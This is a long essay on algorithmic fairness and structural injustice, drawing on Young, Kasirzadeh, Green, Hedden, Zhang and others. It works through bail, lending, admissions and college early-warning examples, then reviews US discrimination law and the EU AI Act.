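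Suppose that 50% of defendants with a previous conviction reoffend, compared with 20% of those without one, and that in a just society the figures would be 25% and 15%. A conviction would still help predict reoffending in the just society, but the gap would be 10 percentage points instead of 30. Loi and colleagues require evidence to "retain its probative value", which could mean all of its value or only some. In their view, neighbourhood crime records fail this requirement because the records' value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. By that standard, convictions would also fail, as would most social facts. A court could instead treat a conviction as evidence of only the smaller gap, but it would need a way to estimate that gap.

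It might help to measure, in the actual world, how well convictions predict reoffending among people who grew up in prosperous areas that the police did not patrol heavily. If the gap there were also 30 points, it would be harder to argue that the gap depended on segregation and poverty. If it were only 10 points, that would support Loi and colleagues. The comparison would not be conclusive, because people with convictions from prosperous areas may be unusual in other ways.

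People would also have to agree on what counts as unjust. Zip codes might still predict default in a country without racial segregation if its rich and poor lived in different places. Zip codes would fail the test for someone who thinks such inequality is unjust and removes it from the imagined world, but pass for someone who thinks it is fair and leaves it in. Loan data could not settle that disagreement. Darnell's lender has an easier task under Hellman's principle, because it has to judge only whether discrimination probably lowered his income, not what income would predict in a world without discrimination.

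## Structural injustice as an account of what goes wrong

Hellman's duty concerns people who have already suffered a wrong. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), the political theorist Iris Marion Young describes a woman who may lose her home although nobody has wronged her. Young thinks this is still an injustice, and some philosophers of algorithms use her theory to explain what fairness tests miss.

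### Sandy's search for a home

Sandy is a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her run-down apartment building in the city to turn it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer to work. The few apartments near the mall cost too much, and the ones she can afford are a long bus ride away, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. With eviction close, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from the mall. Then she learns she must deposit three months' rent. She no longer has the money and may become homeless.

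Young denies that this is just bad luck, because a city that leaves housing mostly to the market will predictably have too few decent cheap apartments. Yet nobody in particular is to blame. The rental agent went out of his way to help, the landlord was free to sell, and the well-paid people who wanted to live downtown only gave developers a reason to convert old buildings.

On her account, a social structure includes the rules, habits, resources and physical things, such as roads, that past actions have left behind and that limit what people can do now. People keep a structure going by acting within it, often without meaning to. Sandy prefers the suburbs partly because other people do. When many people act on that preference, good schools and shops follow them, and parts of the city decline.

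Young's best-known definition of structural injustice appears in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. On her account, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups "under systematic threat of domination", or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. The same processes allow others to dominate or give them a wide range of opportunities.

Young contrasts structural injustice with wrongs that one person does to another and with wrongs that result from a specific policy of a state or other powerful institution. A landlord who turns away black tenants out of prejudice commits the first kind of wrong, and a law that keeps black families out of a district is an example of the second. Either can help to build an unjust structure, but Sandy would be in trouble even without them. Sandy's case also differs from that of Amy, whose higher insurance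 premium results from one man's violence. Young still wants people to study history, to learn how a structure works and how to change it.

Sandy's race matters to anyone who audits algorithms. If landlords chose tenants with a tool that satisfied equalized odds for black and white applicants, she would still not have the money for the deposit.

In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff questions parts of the definition. He points out that a structure can harm people without the harm being unjust. If millions of shoppers start buying online, many shops will lose business, but it is debatable whether the shopkeepers suffer an injustice. He thinks the clearest cases of injustice are those where the harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged. He also doubts that somebody else has to benefit for an injustice to be structural,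 since Sandy's position would be just as bad if nobody gained from it.

### What a focus on distribution leaves out

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young had already criticized philosophers for treating justice as a question of who should get which benefits and burdens. She thought this approach took for granted the institutions that produce a distribution. She also thought it encouraged people to talk about power and opportunity as things one could own, when they depend on relations between people.

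In one of Young's examples, a major employer in an Ohio city announces that it will close its plant and put half the city out of work. The residents laugh at talk of compensation. They object that a private company can decide their city's future without consulting them. In another example, clerical workers spend all day typing numbers into a computer while their employer monitors their speed. Young thinks they would have a complaint about the work even if they earned $30,000 a year.

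A defender of the distributive approach could naturally say that the residents want a larger share of decision-making power. But this tells us little until someone specifies which decisions the company may no longer make alone, and those are facts about rules. Young also thought distribution mattered, and wrote that getting basic goods to people in severe need should come first.

### Responsibility without blame

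When something goes wrong, we usually look for the person whose voluntary action caused it, so that we can punish them or make them pay compensation. Young calls this the liability model. It is indispensable in law, and she thinks banks that practise redlining and landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame and punishment. But the model does not work well for Sandy's situation, because nobody can trace the shortage of apartments to particular people's decisions.

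Young therefore proposes a second kind of responsibility, which she first called political responsibility and later the *social connection model*. People who take part in the processes that produce an injustice share a responsibility to change those processes, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They can decide how, but usually have to act together, often through the state. Victims such as Sandy share the responsibility too. She has a strong interest in better housing policy and may see problems in a proposal that a planner would miss.

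One could object that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young answers that people should consider how they are connected to an injustice, how much power they have over it, whether they benefit from it, and what interest they have in changing it. City officials can do more about housing than tenants can. Affluent renters have little power as individuals, but they can adapt to change without serious hardship, so Young thinks they have a special responsibility to support reform. In a later version, she also considers whether people already belong to a group that can act together, such as a union or a church.

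### Mandy's loan

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) applies the theory to Mandy, a low-paid single mother much like Sandy. She lives in a city where a large technology company has helped drive up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a bank loan, and an algorithm linked to the company decides who gets one. After public protests, the company makes the algorithm satisfy a criterion of equal opportunity. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice. But rents are as high as before, and she will probably struggle to repay the debt.

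The argument's first premise is that an algorithm is part of the institutions in which people use it. Fairness metrics are "locally distributive": they assess only how the algorithm allocates something, such as loans or errors. The data do not include the company's effect on rents. Kasirzadeh concludes that satisfying a metric does not show that a company has treated people like Mandy justly, and that its staff should ask whether the metric does anything about the source of her trouble.

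The case against the company's announcement is convincing. Kasirzadeh goes further and calls the fairness of the loan decision "largely beside the point", which is harder to accept. If the bank had refused Mandy because of her race, she would have had another serious complaint, even though her rent would have been the same. Elsewhere in the paper, Kasirzadeh describes distributive and structural justice as complements, which seems a better statement of the view.

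Some of what the metric misses can also be measured. Liu and colleagues' model of lending estimates whether a loan will leave a borrower better or worse off. A lender could have used it to anticipate Mandy's debt, but it would not have helped anyone decide what to do about the rents.

### Equal accuracy and unequal care

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, argue that bias is not just a feature of an algorithm. On their definition, AI bias exists when AI systems and other social factors together make existing inequalities worse, so that some groups face more undeserved burdens while others gain unearned benefits. They use medicine to show how this can happen at each stage of a tool's development:

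| Stage | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing a problem | In the US, cystic fibrosis gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe. The first mostly affects white people and the second mostly affects black people. |
| Collecting data | Most of the medical data used to train AI comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. |
| Building the model | A score that predicts whether a vaginal birth will succeed after a caesarean takes race as an input, and is lower for black and Hispanic women. |
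| Using the tool | Rich hospitals can buy a tool to assist their doctors, while poorer ones may have to rely on it in place of doctors. |

Lin and Chen conclude that a tool can work equally well for every group and still help to reproduce an unjust structure. Suppose doctors detect 70% of cases of an eye disease in each of two groups, and a new tool detects 90% in each. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other attend hospitals that can afford the tool, detection rises to 86% in the first group and 76% in the second. The tool has created a gap of ten percentage points in detection, even though its false negative rate is the same for both groups.

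It is unclear whether this should count as bias, because the tool has made both groups better off and the gap comes from a shortage of money in some hospitals. Withdrawing the tool would close the gap but harm both groups. The sensible response is to get it into poorer hospitals, which requires money rather than a better algorithm. This supports Lin and Chen's claim that engineers cannot solve the problem alone.

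They also follow Young in looking beyond distribution. A health-tracking app that could not record menstruation, for example, gave the impression that women's health was unimportant, which matters even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result.

### Matching an ideal in an unjust world

Political philosophers distinguish between ideal and non-ideal theory. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society and judges our own by how far it falls short. A non-ideal theorist starts with an actual complaint, looks for its causes, and asks who could address them. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue that most work on fairness metrics is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers assume that some rate would be equal in a fair world, measure the gap, and adjust the algorithm to close it.

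Similar gaps can have different causes. In American universities, black students are under-represented compared with white students, and white students are under-represented compared with East Asian students. Both gaps violate demographic parity. But discrimination against black people helps to explain their under-representation, whereas East Asian students have done well despite discrimination against them, so a university would be mistaken to treat the two gaps alike.

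Closing a gap directly can also hurt people it is meant to help. In 2018, Lipton and two colleagues studied methods that equalize admission rates for men and women without using applicants' sex. When they tested one on admissions data from a computer science graduate programme, it favoured applicants in subfields that attract more women.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply. Of the men, 80 apply in machine learning and 20 in human-computer interaction; of the women, 40 and 60 do. The department would normally admit half of the machine learning applicants and a quarter of the others. If it cannot use sex, it can equalize the rates for men and women only by admitting the same share of each subfield:

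| | Normal admissions | Equal rates for men and women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men admitted | 45 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Women admitted | 35 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Women admitted in machine learning | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Women admitted in human-computer interaction | 15 of 60 | 24 of 60 |

The department has achieved parity, but fewer women will now study machine learning, where they were already a minority. Future applicants may also learn that women are better off avoiding the field.

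Companies can still use parity to reassure the public. Fazelpour and Lipton note that pymetrics advertised its hiring system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact on black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they tested.

Fazelpour and Lipton also take the impossibility theorems to confirm that we do not live in an ideal world, and that no single decision maker can remove every disparity by changing its predictions. The second point is right, but the first does not follow from the theorems, because groups can have different base rates for reasons other than injustice. Women get breast cancer far more often than men and still would in a perfectly just society, so even there an imperfect test for it could not satisfy both equalized odds and calibration.

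In 2022, Fazelpour, Lipton and the philosopher David Danks argued that we should judge the path by which a society changes as well as the state it reaches. Suppose two hiring policies would each raise women's share of an occupation from 20% to 50% in ten years. The first raises it by three points a year. The second lowers it to 10% for most of the decade, and its late recovery depends on a single government grant. An auditor who looked only at the intended result would rate the policies equally, but most people would prefer the first. It is better for the women who apply in the meantime, and it does not rely on one grant. Looking at the whole period also matters because a gap can grow while error rates stay equal.

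As Kasirzadeh summarizes their view, Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach hold that relying on an algorithm is procedurally unjust against a background of structural injustice. Their premise is that a just procedure treats relevantly similar cases alike. In an unjust society, people with the same record may have acquired it in very different ways, and an algorithm cannot determine by itself which differences are relevant. For example, two loan applicants may each have missed three payments, one because he gambled and the other because her employer cut her shifts without notice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach infer that officials who use algorithms should do so cautiously, questioning the output, thinking for themselves about which cases are alike, and looking for more information when they are unsure.

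This is good advice for an official who has the time and will use it well. But the doctors who reviewed the hospital tool's recommendations corrected only a little of its bias, and prejudice may influence a loan officer who is free to decide which differences matter. The people who supervise algorithms may therefore not supply what the algorithms lack.

### Measuring neighbourhoods

If structures matter this much, it would help to measure them. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose a way to start. The paper first appeared in 2025, and Kasirzadeh is one of its authors. They want auditors to study *social determinants* alongside protected attributes such as race and sex. A social determinant has three features:

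- It describes a context that people share, such as a neighbourhood or an institution.
- It varies between contexts largely because of social forces, such as policy or investment.
- If it is an average over people, nobody drew the boundaries of the group according to the characteristic being measured.

School funding per pupil in a zip code area counts as a social determinant. An applicant's race does not, because it belongs to the individual. Neither does the zip code itself, which is a label and can't be improved the way a government can improve school funding. The racial composition of a zip code area also counts, but that of a historically redlined district does not, because officials drew the district's boundaries by race.

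Tang and colleagues argue that protected attributes hide large differences within a group. Using census data from California, they found that the median income of African American women was $38,000 a year in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit that treated these women as one group would miss these differences. But the figures do not show that the areas caused them. Tang and colleagues sorted the areas by an index of socio-economic disadvantage, which we would expect to correlate with low income, and people who earn more can afford to move to less deprived areas.

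The medical example is more informative and uses about 54,000 breast screening records from around 45,000 patients of one American health system between 2012 and 2022. The average age at first screening differed by more than three years between white women in the least and most deprived areas, although the health system used the same guidelines everywhere. Transport and access to care may explain part of the gap. A comparison by race and sex could not have detected it, since both groups were white women.

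They then simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor region. When women had their first screening at the ages typical of that region, 1,367 cancers were caught early. With the rich region's ages, 1,461 were caught early, about 7% more. Tang and colleagues say that this does not establish what causes the delay. They also counted a cancer as caught early whenever the first screening came no later than the cancer, so earlier screening was bound to improve the result.

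The proposal also includes a mathematical model of college admissions, in which a quota for an under-represented minority can hurt poor applicants from the majority. The model assumes that the region where people live affects how well prepared they are, but that race makes no further difference. Suppose a college has 200 minority and 800 majority applicants, and reserves 36 of its 100 places for the minority. It then admits 18% of minority applicants and 8% of majority applicants. Suppose it applies these rates separately in a rich region and a poor one, which is one way to arrive at the paper's formula.

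If 18% of applicants in the rich region score above 80, minority applicants there need a score of 80. If only 5% of applicants in the poor region score that high, the top 8% of majority applicants there include some who score below 80, so their cut-off is lower. But if the poor region's schools improve until 12% of its applicants score above 80, the top 8% all score above 80, and a majority applicant from the poor region needs a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich one. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox because the quota is more likely to create a new disadvantage as the old one shrinks.

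The paradox depends on how the college uses its quota. If it set one cut-off for each race across both regions, majority applicants would face the higher cut-off no matter how unequal the regions were. Either way, the college could avoid much of the problem by considering both race and region, which is close to what Tang and colleagues recommend.

Tang and colleagues suggest comparing predicted outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation, much as demographic parity compares them across races. A critic could fairly say that, in one sense, this makes a social determinant just one more attribute to test. Tang and colleagues reply that an auditor usually wants a tool's predictions to be unaffected by such differences, whereas they want to find the conditions behind the differences so that someone can change them. A critic might also say that causal models already include neighbourhoods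 as effects of race. Tang and colleagues answer that changing a person's race in a model does not show what would happen if a government improved the neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods also affect people of every race, and one person's higher income can improve an area for others, an effect that models of separate individuals leave out.

These are good reasons to collect the data, but a deprivation index measures people's living conditions and not who has the power to change them. It would record that Sandy's district was poor without showing who could change the city's housing policy. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), avoid this difficulty by using "structural injustice" more narrowly, to mean that departures from an ideal distribution fall unfairly on some groups. An auditor can measure this once people agree on the ideal, but Hertweck, Heitz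 and Loi say plainly that it is not what Young meant.

### Guidance, fault and responsibility

Critics often complain that Young's theory gives too little guidance. Wolff, who is sympathetic to Young, warns that talk of structures can be a form of "intellectual laziness" and can make people feel that nothing will help. A judge setting bail cannot reform the housing market, and the theory provides no standard for what risk justifies detention. Fazelpour and Lipton accept that no formula will replace human judgement about causes and duties.

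The theory gives some guidance to people who design policies. In the admissions example, a department that asked why few women applied in machine learning would have a reason to reject a method that admitted even fewer of them. Lin and Chen offer recommendations for people in different roles, and Ben Green has proposed a method for turning this kind of analysis into reforms. This work offers little help to the judge, who still needs a theory of when detention is justified.

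Another objection is that the theory attributes society's faults to algorithms. Hedden would say that a well-calibrated tool can be fair even if the society around it is not. Lin and Chen largely agree with him about where the problem lies, and they quote his remark that the unfairness may come from background conditions or from how people use the predictions. They disagree with him about whether to call the result AI bias. Hedden's usage is clearer because it distinguishes a badly made tool from a well-made tool in a bad situation.

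But the developers of a well-made tool may still have a responsibility to help change the situation. Young's theory can explain this, since on her view people can share responsibility for a structure without being at fault. The complaint is stronger when nobody can identify what the algorithm adds to the injustice. If a court stopped using COMPAS and its judges detained the same people, the injustice behind the arrest records would be just as great.

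Others worry that if everyone is responsible, the most culpable people will escape blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of American voters, who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. Wolff agrees with critics who say powerful people sometimes create oppressive structures on purpose. The same worry applies to Mandy's case, because the technology company did far more to raise rents than her neighbours did.

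Young can answer that her model supplements blame and does not replace it. Both can apply to the hospital tool. Its manufacturer may not have been at fault for predicting costs, but it would have deserved blame if it had ignored Obermeyer and colleagues' findings. It helped to develop a better label, but this did not change the reasons black patients had received less care. Hospitals, insurers and governments have more power over those reasons than the manufacturer does.

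## What each account tells a decision maker to do

A judge ruling on bail decides who waits for trial in jail, and the court can often decide which risk assessment tool to use and how high a score justifies detention. The judge cannot rebuild a neighbourhood or change how the police patrol it, but the accounts of fairness have different implications for the decisions that the judge and the court can make.

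### One court and 1,600 defendants

Suppose a court has a calibrated tool that gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.2. The court sees 800 defendants from each of two groups. In Group A, 400 people score 0.6 and 400 score 0.2. In Group B, 200 score 0.6 and 600 score 0.2. If the court released everyone, 320 people in Group A and 240 in Group B would commit a new crime before trial. Group A's scores are higher partly because of segregation and poverty.

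| Policy | Detained from A | Detained from B | Harmless people detained | Future offenders released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold of 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 240 | 200 |
| Equalized odds | 300 | 275 | 260 | 245 |
| A more lenient rule for Group A | 300 | 200 | 200 | 260 |
| One threshold of 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 560 |

Long would start with a single risk threshold for both groups, as would Corbett-Davies and Goel, because it treats people with the same risk alike. With a threshold of 0.5, the decision maker detains a third of the harmless people in Group A and a seventh of those in Group B.

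Equalized odds forbids that difference. If all mistakes count equally, the best way to remove it is to release 100 of Group A's high scorers and jail 75 of Group B's low scorers, choosing both sets at random. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of 44%. But the court makes 505 mistakes instead of 440, and it jails 75 people who each had an 80% chance of staying out of trouble. On Grant's version of the criterion, people qualify for release if their risk is low enough. The first policy already meets that version, provided the scores are everyone's true risks.

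A court that adopted a causal definition would first ask why Group A has more high scores. If the tool counts old arrests and the court thinks heavy patrols produced many of them, the court would have to remove or correct the part of the score that comes from those arrests. Counterfactual fairness excludes every influence of race, which could leave the tool unable to tell defendants apart. The tool would then give all 1,600 defendants a score of 0.35, and a court with a threshold of 0.5 would release them all.

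Hellman's duty gives the court a reason not to detain people whose risk results from injustice, though public safety may outweigh that reason. Loi and colleagues would be wary of jailing anyone on such evidence but would welcome using it to offer help. Followers of Young would ask who has the power to change bail and the conditions that raise Group A's risk.

The accounts agree more than they first appear to. Apart from strict equalized odds, none gives the court a good reason to jail the 75 low scorers. All of them allow the court to offer high scorers help with housing or transport, since a harmless person who gets help by mistake loses little, and all of them permit a higher threshold. If wrongful detention is twice as bad as wrongful release, Long's formula sets the threshold at 67%, and the court releases everyone in this example, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups. For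 harmless defendants, raising the threshold matters far more than the choice between the first three policies.

It can also lead to more crime. Suppose the court releases all 600 high scorers with help that cuts their reoffending from 60% to 40%. Then 440 of the 1,600 defendants commit a new crime, compared with 200 under the first policy. The court has kept 600 people out of jail, including 240 who would not have reoffended even without help, but 240 more defendants commit crimes. Whether this is justified depends on the relative value of liberty and safety, which neither equalized odds nor calibration can determine.

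### Hedden's congestion charge

Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, advises against using a predictive tool to pursue every social aim. By analogy, a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality might charge people for driving at rush hour. The charge takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes, so the city might be tempted to drop it or exempt them. Hedden thinks the city would do better to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners.

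A commuter who pays $1,000 a year in charges for driving and gets $1,000 off her tax is no poorer, and she still saves money whenever she takes the bus. Exempting her from the charges would remove that incentive. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate tool while the government pursued equality through reparations, criminal justice reform or the tax system.

Hedden could accept different thresholds for different groups, including the lenient rule for Group A, and still deny that the scores were unfair. In his view, different thresholds change how a court acts on its predictions and leave the predictions themselves fair. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed such thresholds for less serious, non-violent crimes.

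The analogy works less well for jail than for traffic. The tax cut gives money back to the same people who pay the charge. Better schools in Group A's neighbourhoods may lower the next generation's risk, but they don't give a harmless defendant back the months he spent in jail. The less a remedy helps the people a decision harms, the less it can justify leaving that decision as it is.

### Green's three steps

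Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, also wants reform outside the tool, but thinks it is a mistake to start with the tool's fairness. Green calls the usual approach *formal* algorithmic fairness because it assesses one decision in isolation. In the example above, a perfect tool would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration, but the court would still detain 320 people from Group A and 240 from Group B. If oppression raised Group A's risk, the court would be punishing the group for conditions society imposed on it.

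Green's alternative, *substantive* algorithmic fairness, has three steps:

1. Ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the usual fairness methods are appropriate.
2. Look for reforms that reduce the differences (the *relational* response) or reduce the harm to people whom the decision goes against (the *structural* response).
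3. Only then ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

For pretrial detention, the answer to both questions in the first step is yes. Green thinks that racial oppression has led black defendants to reoffend at higher rates, and that the recorded difference is not just an artefact of policing. The relational response is to reduce crime through education, welfare and affordable housing, and to decriminalize conduct that legislators made criminal to subjugate minorities. The structural response is to make a high score less damaging. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports no increase in reoffending there. Courts can also respond to risk with practical support.

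Algorithms have a smaller part in this programme. Some states use them to clear old criminal records, and researchers have used statistical analysis to document the racial effects of stop-and-frisk searches. A redesigned risk tool could also take account of the damage detention does to defendants and their communities.

"Escaping" the impossibility theorem slightly overstates what reform does, because an imperfect tool still can't satisfy both calibration and equalized odds while base rates differ. But the conflict matters much less if a false positive leads to a free bus pass instead of detention, and Green allows that reform might only make the impossibility less troubling. The structural response is also more useful to a court than the relational one, because a court may be able to stop detaining people for minor charges this year, whereas housing policy will take much longer to change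 anyone's risk.

Green disagrees with Hedden mainly about what happens if the court keeps the tool. Green thinks risk scores make detention look like the natural response to high risk and so hinder other reforms. This is possible, but Narayanan, who is sympathetic to deeper reform, points out that it is hard to test whether small improvements prevent larger ones.

### Reparation through the score

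Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, would change both the algorithm and its surroundings. They extend reparation, which usually requires an identifiable wrongdoer and victim, to harms that many institutions produce together. They want algorithms to direct resources to people whom society has deprived of them, and they consider neither equal error rates nor calibration an adequate goal. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, develop the case for replacing fairness with repair and redress.

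*Algorithmic Reparation* envisages court tools that actively protect poor communities of colour, especially poor black men. A court might require a higher risk before detaining a black defendant, or adjust risk scores to account for heavy policing. If an algorithm cannot help protect these communities, the court should not use one. The paper is clear about which way to move the detention threshold but gives no formula for how far.

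Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion by a more specific argument, based on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's theory of *relational equality*. The theory holds that people can relate as equals only if everyone has the basic capabilities they need as human beings, as participants in the economy and as citizens. Detention can damage a person's health, cost them a job, push them into a guilty plea and make it hard to vote. Where many people are already in jail, each further detention also harms families and neighbours. Zhang concludes that if a court uses risk scores at all, it should lower them for black defendants, though ending pretrial detention might be fairer still.

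Much of this argument concerns neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates, and it applies equally to a white defendant who lives in one. Zhang accepts that the groups who should benefit may vary from city to city. The argument from stigma depends more on race, because jailing more black defendants strengthens the association of blackness with crime wherever those defendants live.

The lenient rule in the table frees 40 more harmless people than the first policy, but also 60 people who will commit a crime. If the city is segregated, many of their victims may belong to Group A. Zhang replies that detention causes some crime too. A 2018 study followed defendants for two years and found that those detained for at least three days were more likely to be rearrested than those released sooner, even after controlling for initial risk. Green cites the same study as finding that detention had no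 net effect on future crime. If that is generally true, the last column of the table greatly exaggerates the benefit of detention, because it leaves out crimes committed after the trial. Zhang would let local communities decide the remaining trade-off between fairness and safety democratically.

### When the other remedy never comes

Hedden recognizes that separate remedies may be unavailable. Voters may reject reparations, and a county that can choose its risk tool cannot rewrite national tax law. A company that sells tools can recommend thresholds but often cannot make a court use them. Some side effects, such as a stereotype that the scores reinforce, may be impossible to prevent.

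In such cases, he accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify a fair tool or stop using it. He calls the more complicated congestion charge a second-best solution and denies that fairness itself requires it. He leaves open whether governments have stricter duties here than companies.

This concession removes much of the practical disagreement with Green and Zhang. All three could tell the same court to detain fewer people from Group A. Hedden would say that the predictions were fair and the court had other reasons to depart from them, and Zhang would say that fairness required the departure. The difference still matters to an engineer, because on Hedden's view reporting the original scores as biased would be a mistake.

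A court should also acknowledge which remedies exist. Tax cuts and housing programmes that are never enacted do not compensate anyone, including harmless defendants. If no remedy is likely, the court has to judge its policy by its effects on the people in front of it. It may still be able to raise the threshold, stop detaining people on minor charges or pay for support, without settling whether the original scores were fair.

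### Corrections in practice

There is less evidence about what happens when people try to correct unfair tools than there is theory. Narayanan finds only a few cases where an organization identified a discriminatory algorithm and more or less fixed the problem. Facebook changed how it distributes certain advertisements, British police altered a tool that flagged too many people from poor areas, and Amazon abandoned a program for screening CVs. He thinks none of this would have happened without public scrutiny or the threat of legal action.

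Results for bail are mixed. According to Zhang, New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by half between 2015 and 2018 as the state adopted risk tools, but another study found that such tools have little effect on detention. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation in which algorithmic predictions could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% and reduced racial disparities with no increase in crime. But the simulation assumes that judges follow the predictions, and many judges in Kentucky did not.

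The most detailed recent test comes from education. Colleges buy *early warning systems* that predict which students will fail to complete their programmes, so that advisors can contact them. The contract usually prevents the college from changing the model, so it can adjust only the model's output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined what a college can achieve with such adjustments. They had records of 168,550 first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. Since they could not experiment on the vendor's model, they trained a similar one, treated it as closed, and applied six published correction methods to its predictions. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had left out of the training data.

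A positive here is a student who completes the programme in the time allowed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom the model expects to succeed, and whom no advisor contacts. Three of the corrections had these effects:

| Correction | Students | True positive rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change predictions until true positive rates are close | Women | 96.6% → 99.8% | 56.1% → 83.7% |
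| | Men | 93.1% → 99.5% | 40.6% → 73.4% |
| Change predictions in favour of the smaller group | International | 98.1% → 99.0% | 56.3% → 77.3% |
| | Domestic | 92.1% → 92.1% | 43.8% → 43.8% |
| Set thresholds so that half of each group is predicted to succeed | International | 98.1% → 50.0% | 56.3% → 8.7% |
| | Domestic | 92.1% → 62.9% | 43.8% → 16.4% |

The first correction almost removed the gap between women's and men's true positive rates and narrowed the gap in their false positive rates from 15.5 points to 10.3. An auditor checking equalized odds would record an improvement on both measures, even though the model now missed many more struggling students of both sexes. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", in which the figures on the college's dashboard converge while the burden of mistakes on students stays the same or grows.

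The second correction favoured international students because there were fewer of them. But the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students, so the correction widened the gap and hid more struggling international students from advisors. Another of the six methods had the same problem. When the researchers set that method to favour domestic students instead, the gap shrank from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the method missed more struggling domestic students.

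The third correction gave each group nearly the same share of favourable predictions, but did so by flagging about half of all students. In a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisors, each advisor would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The other two methods changed little. One altered 23 predictions when it corrected for age and none when it corrected for gender or residency.

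These results don't show that every correction fails. The researchers' own versions of the methods treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, and a college that knew its students could have chosen differently. The study also used a copy of the kind of model the vendor's platform had selected, and did not observe advisors at work. Still, a county court that buys a closed risk tool is in much the same position as the college. It can move the threshold, but to replace arrests with a better outcome label it would need the manufacturer's help, the kind of help Obermeyer and colleagues had.

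### What the law tests

*Disparate treatment*, one of the two main tests in American discrimination law, prohibits treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It is the test closest to formal equality. Green notes that a higher risk threshold for black defendants would violate it in many instances. This is a serious obstacle to two of the policies in the bail example, equalized odds and the lenient rule for Group A, and also to reparation and Zhang's adjusted scores. A single threshold, whether high or low, does not have this problem.

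*Disparate impact* doctrine covers rules that are neutral on their face but disproportionately burden a protected group. An employer that shows business necessity may still lose if it refused a less harmful alternative. Green sees this as a partial form of substantive equality. Hedden quotes Eidelson's view that prohibitions on disparate impact resemble "a moderate but compulsory practice of positive discrimination", which fits Eidelson's concern with inequality along racial lines. The business necessity defence also brings the doctrine close to Hellman's duty.

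In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Workers can still bring their own cases, because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. The doctrine helps a defendant in a bail hearing less. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose, not just unequal effects, for an equal protection claim under the Constitution.

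New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race, so the nearest statistical criterion is demographic parity. But the city sets no minimum ratio that a tool must reach, so in practice a disparity serves as evidence for others to act on, much as Fleisher recommends. As the pymetrics study showed, an audit that merges data from different employers can miss disparities.

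The European Union's AI Act relies more on procedure. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and law enforcement, will have to examine their data for bias, document their systems and make human oversight possible. The Act does not require them to satisfy equalized odds or calibration. Its approach comes closest to Narayanan's view that people should assess the whole system of decisions, though he warns that the result may be "compliance theater". An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

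Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of their personality. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Viganò and colleagues raise a similar worry about judging people by what others like them have done, and Di Bello and colleagues draw a similar distinction between predictive and diagnostic evidence.
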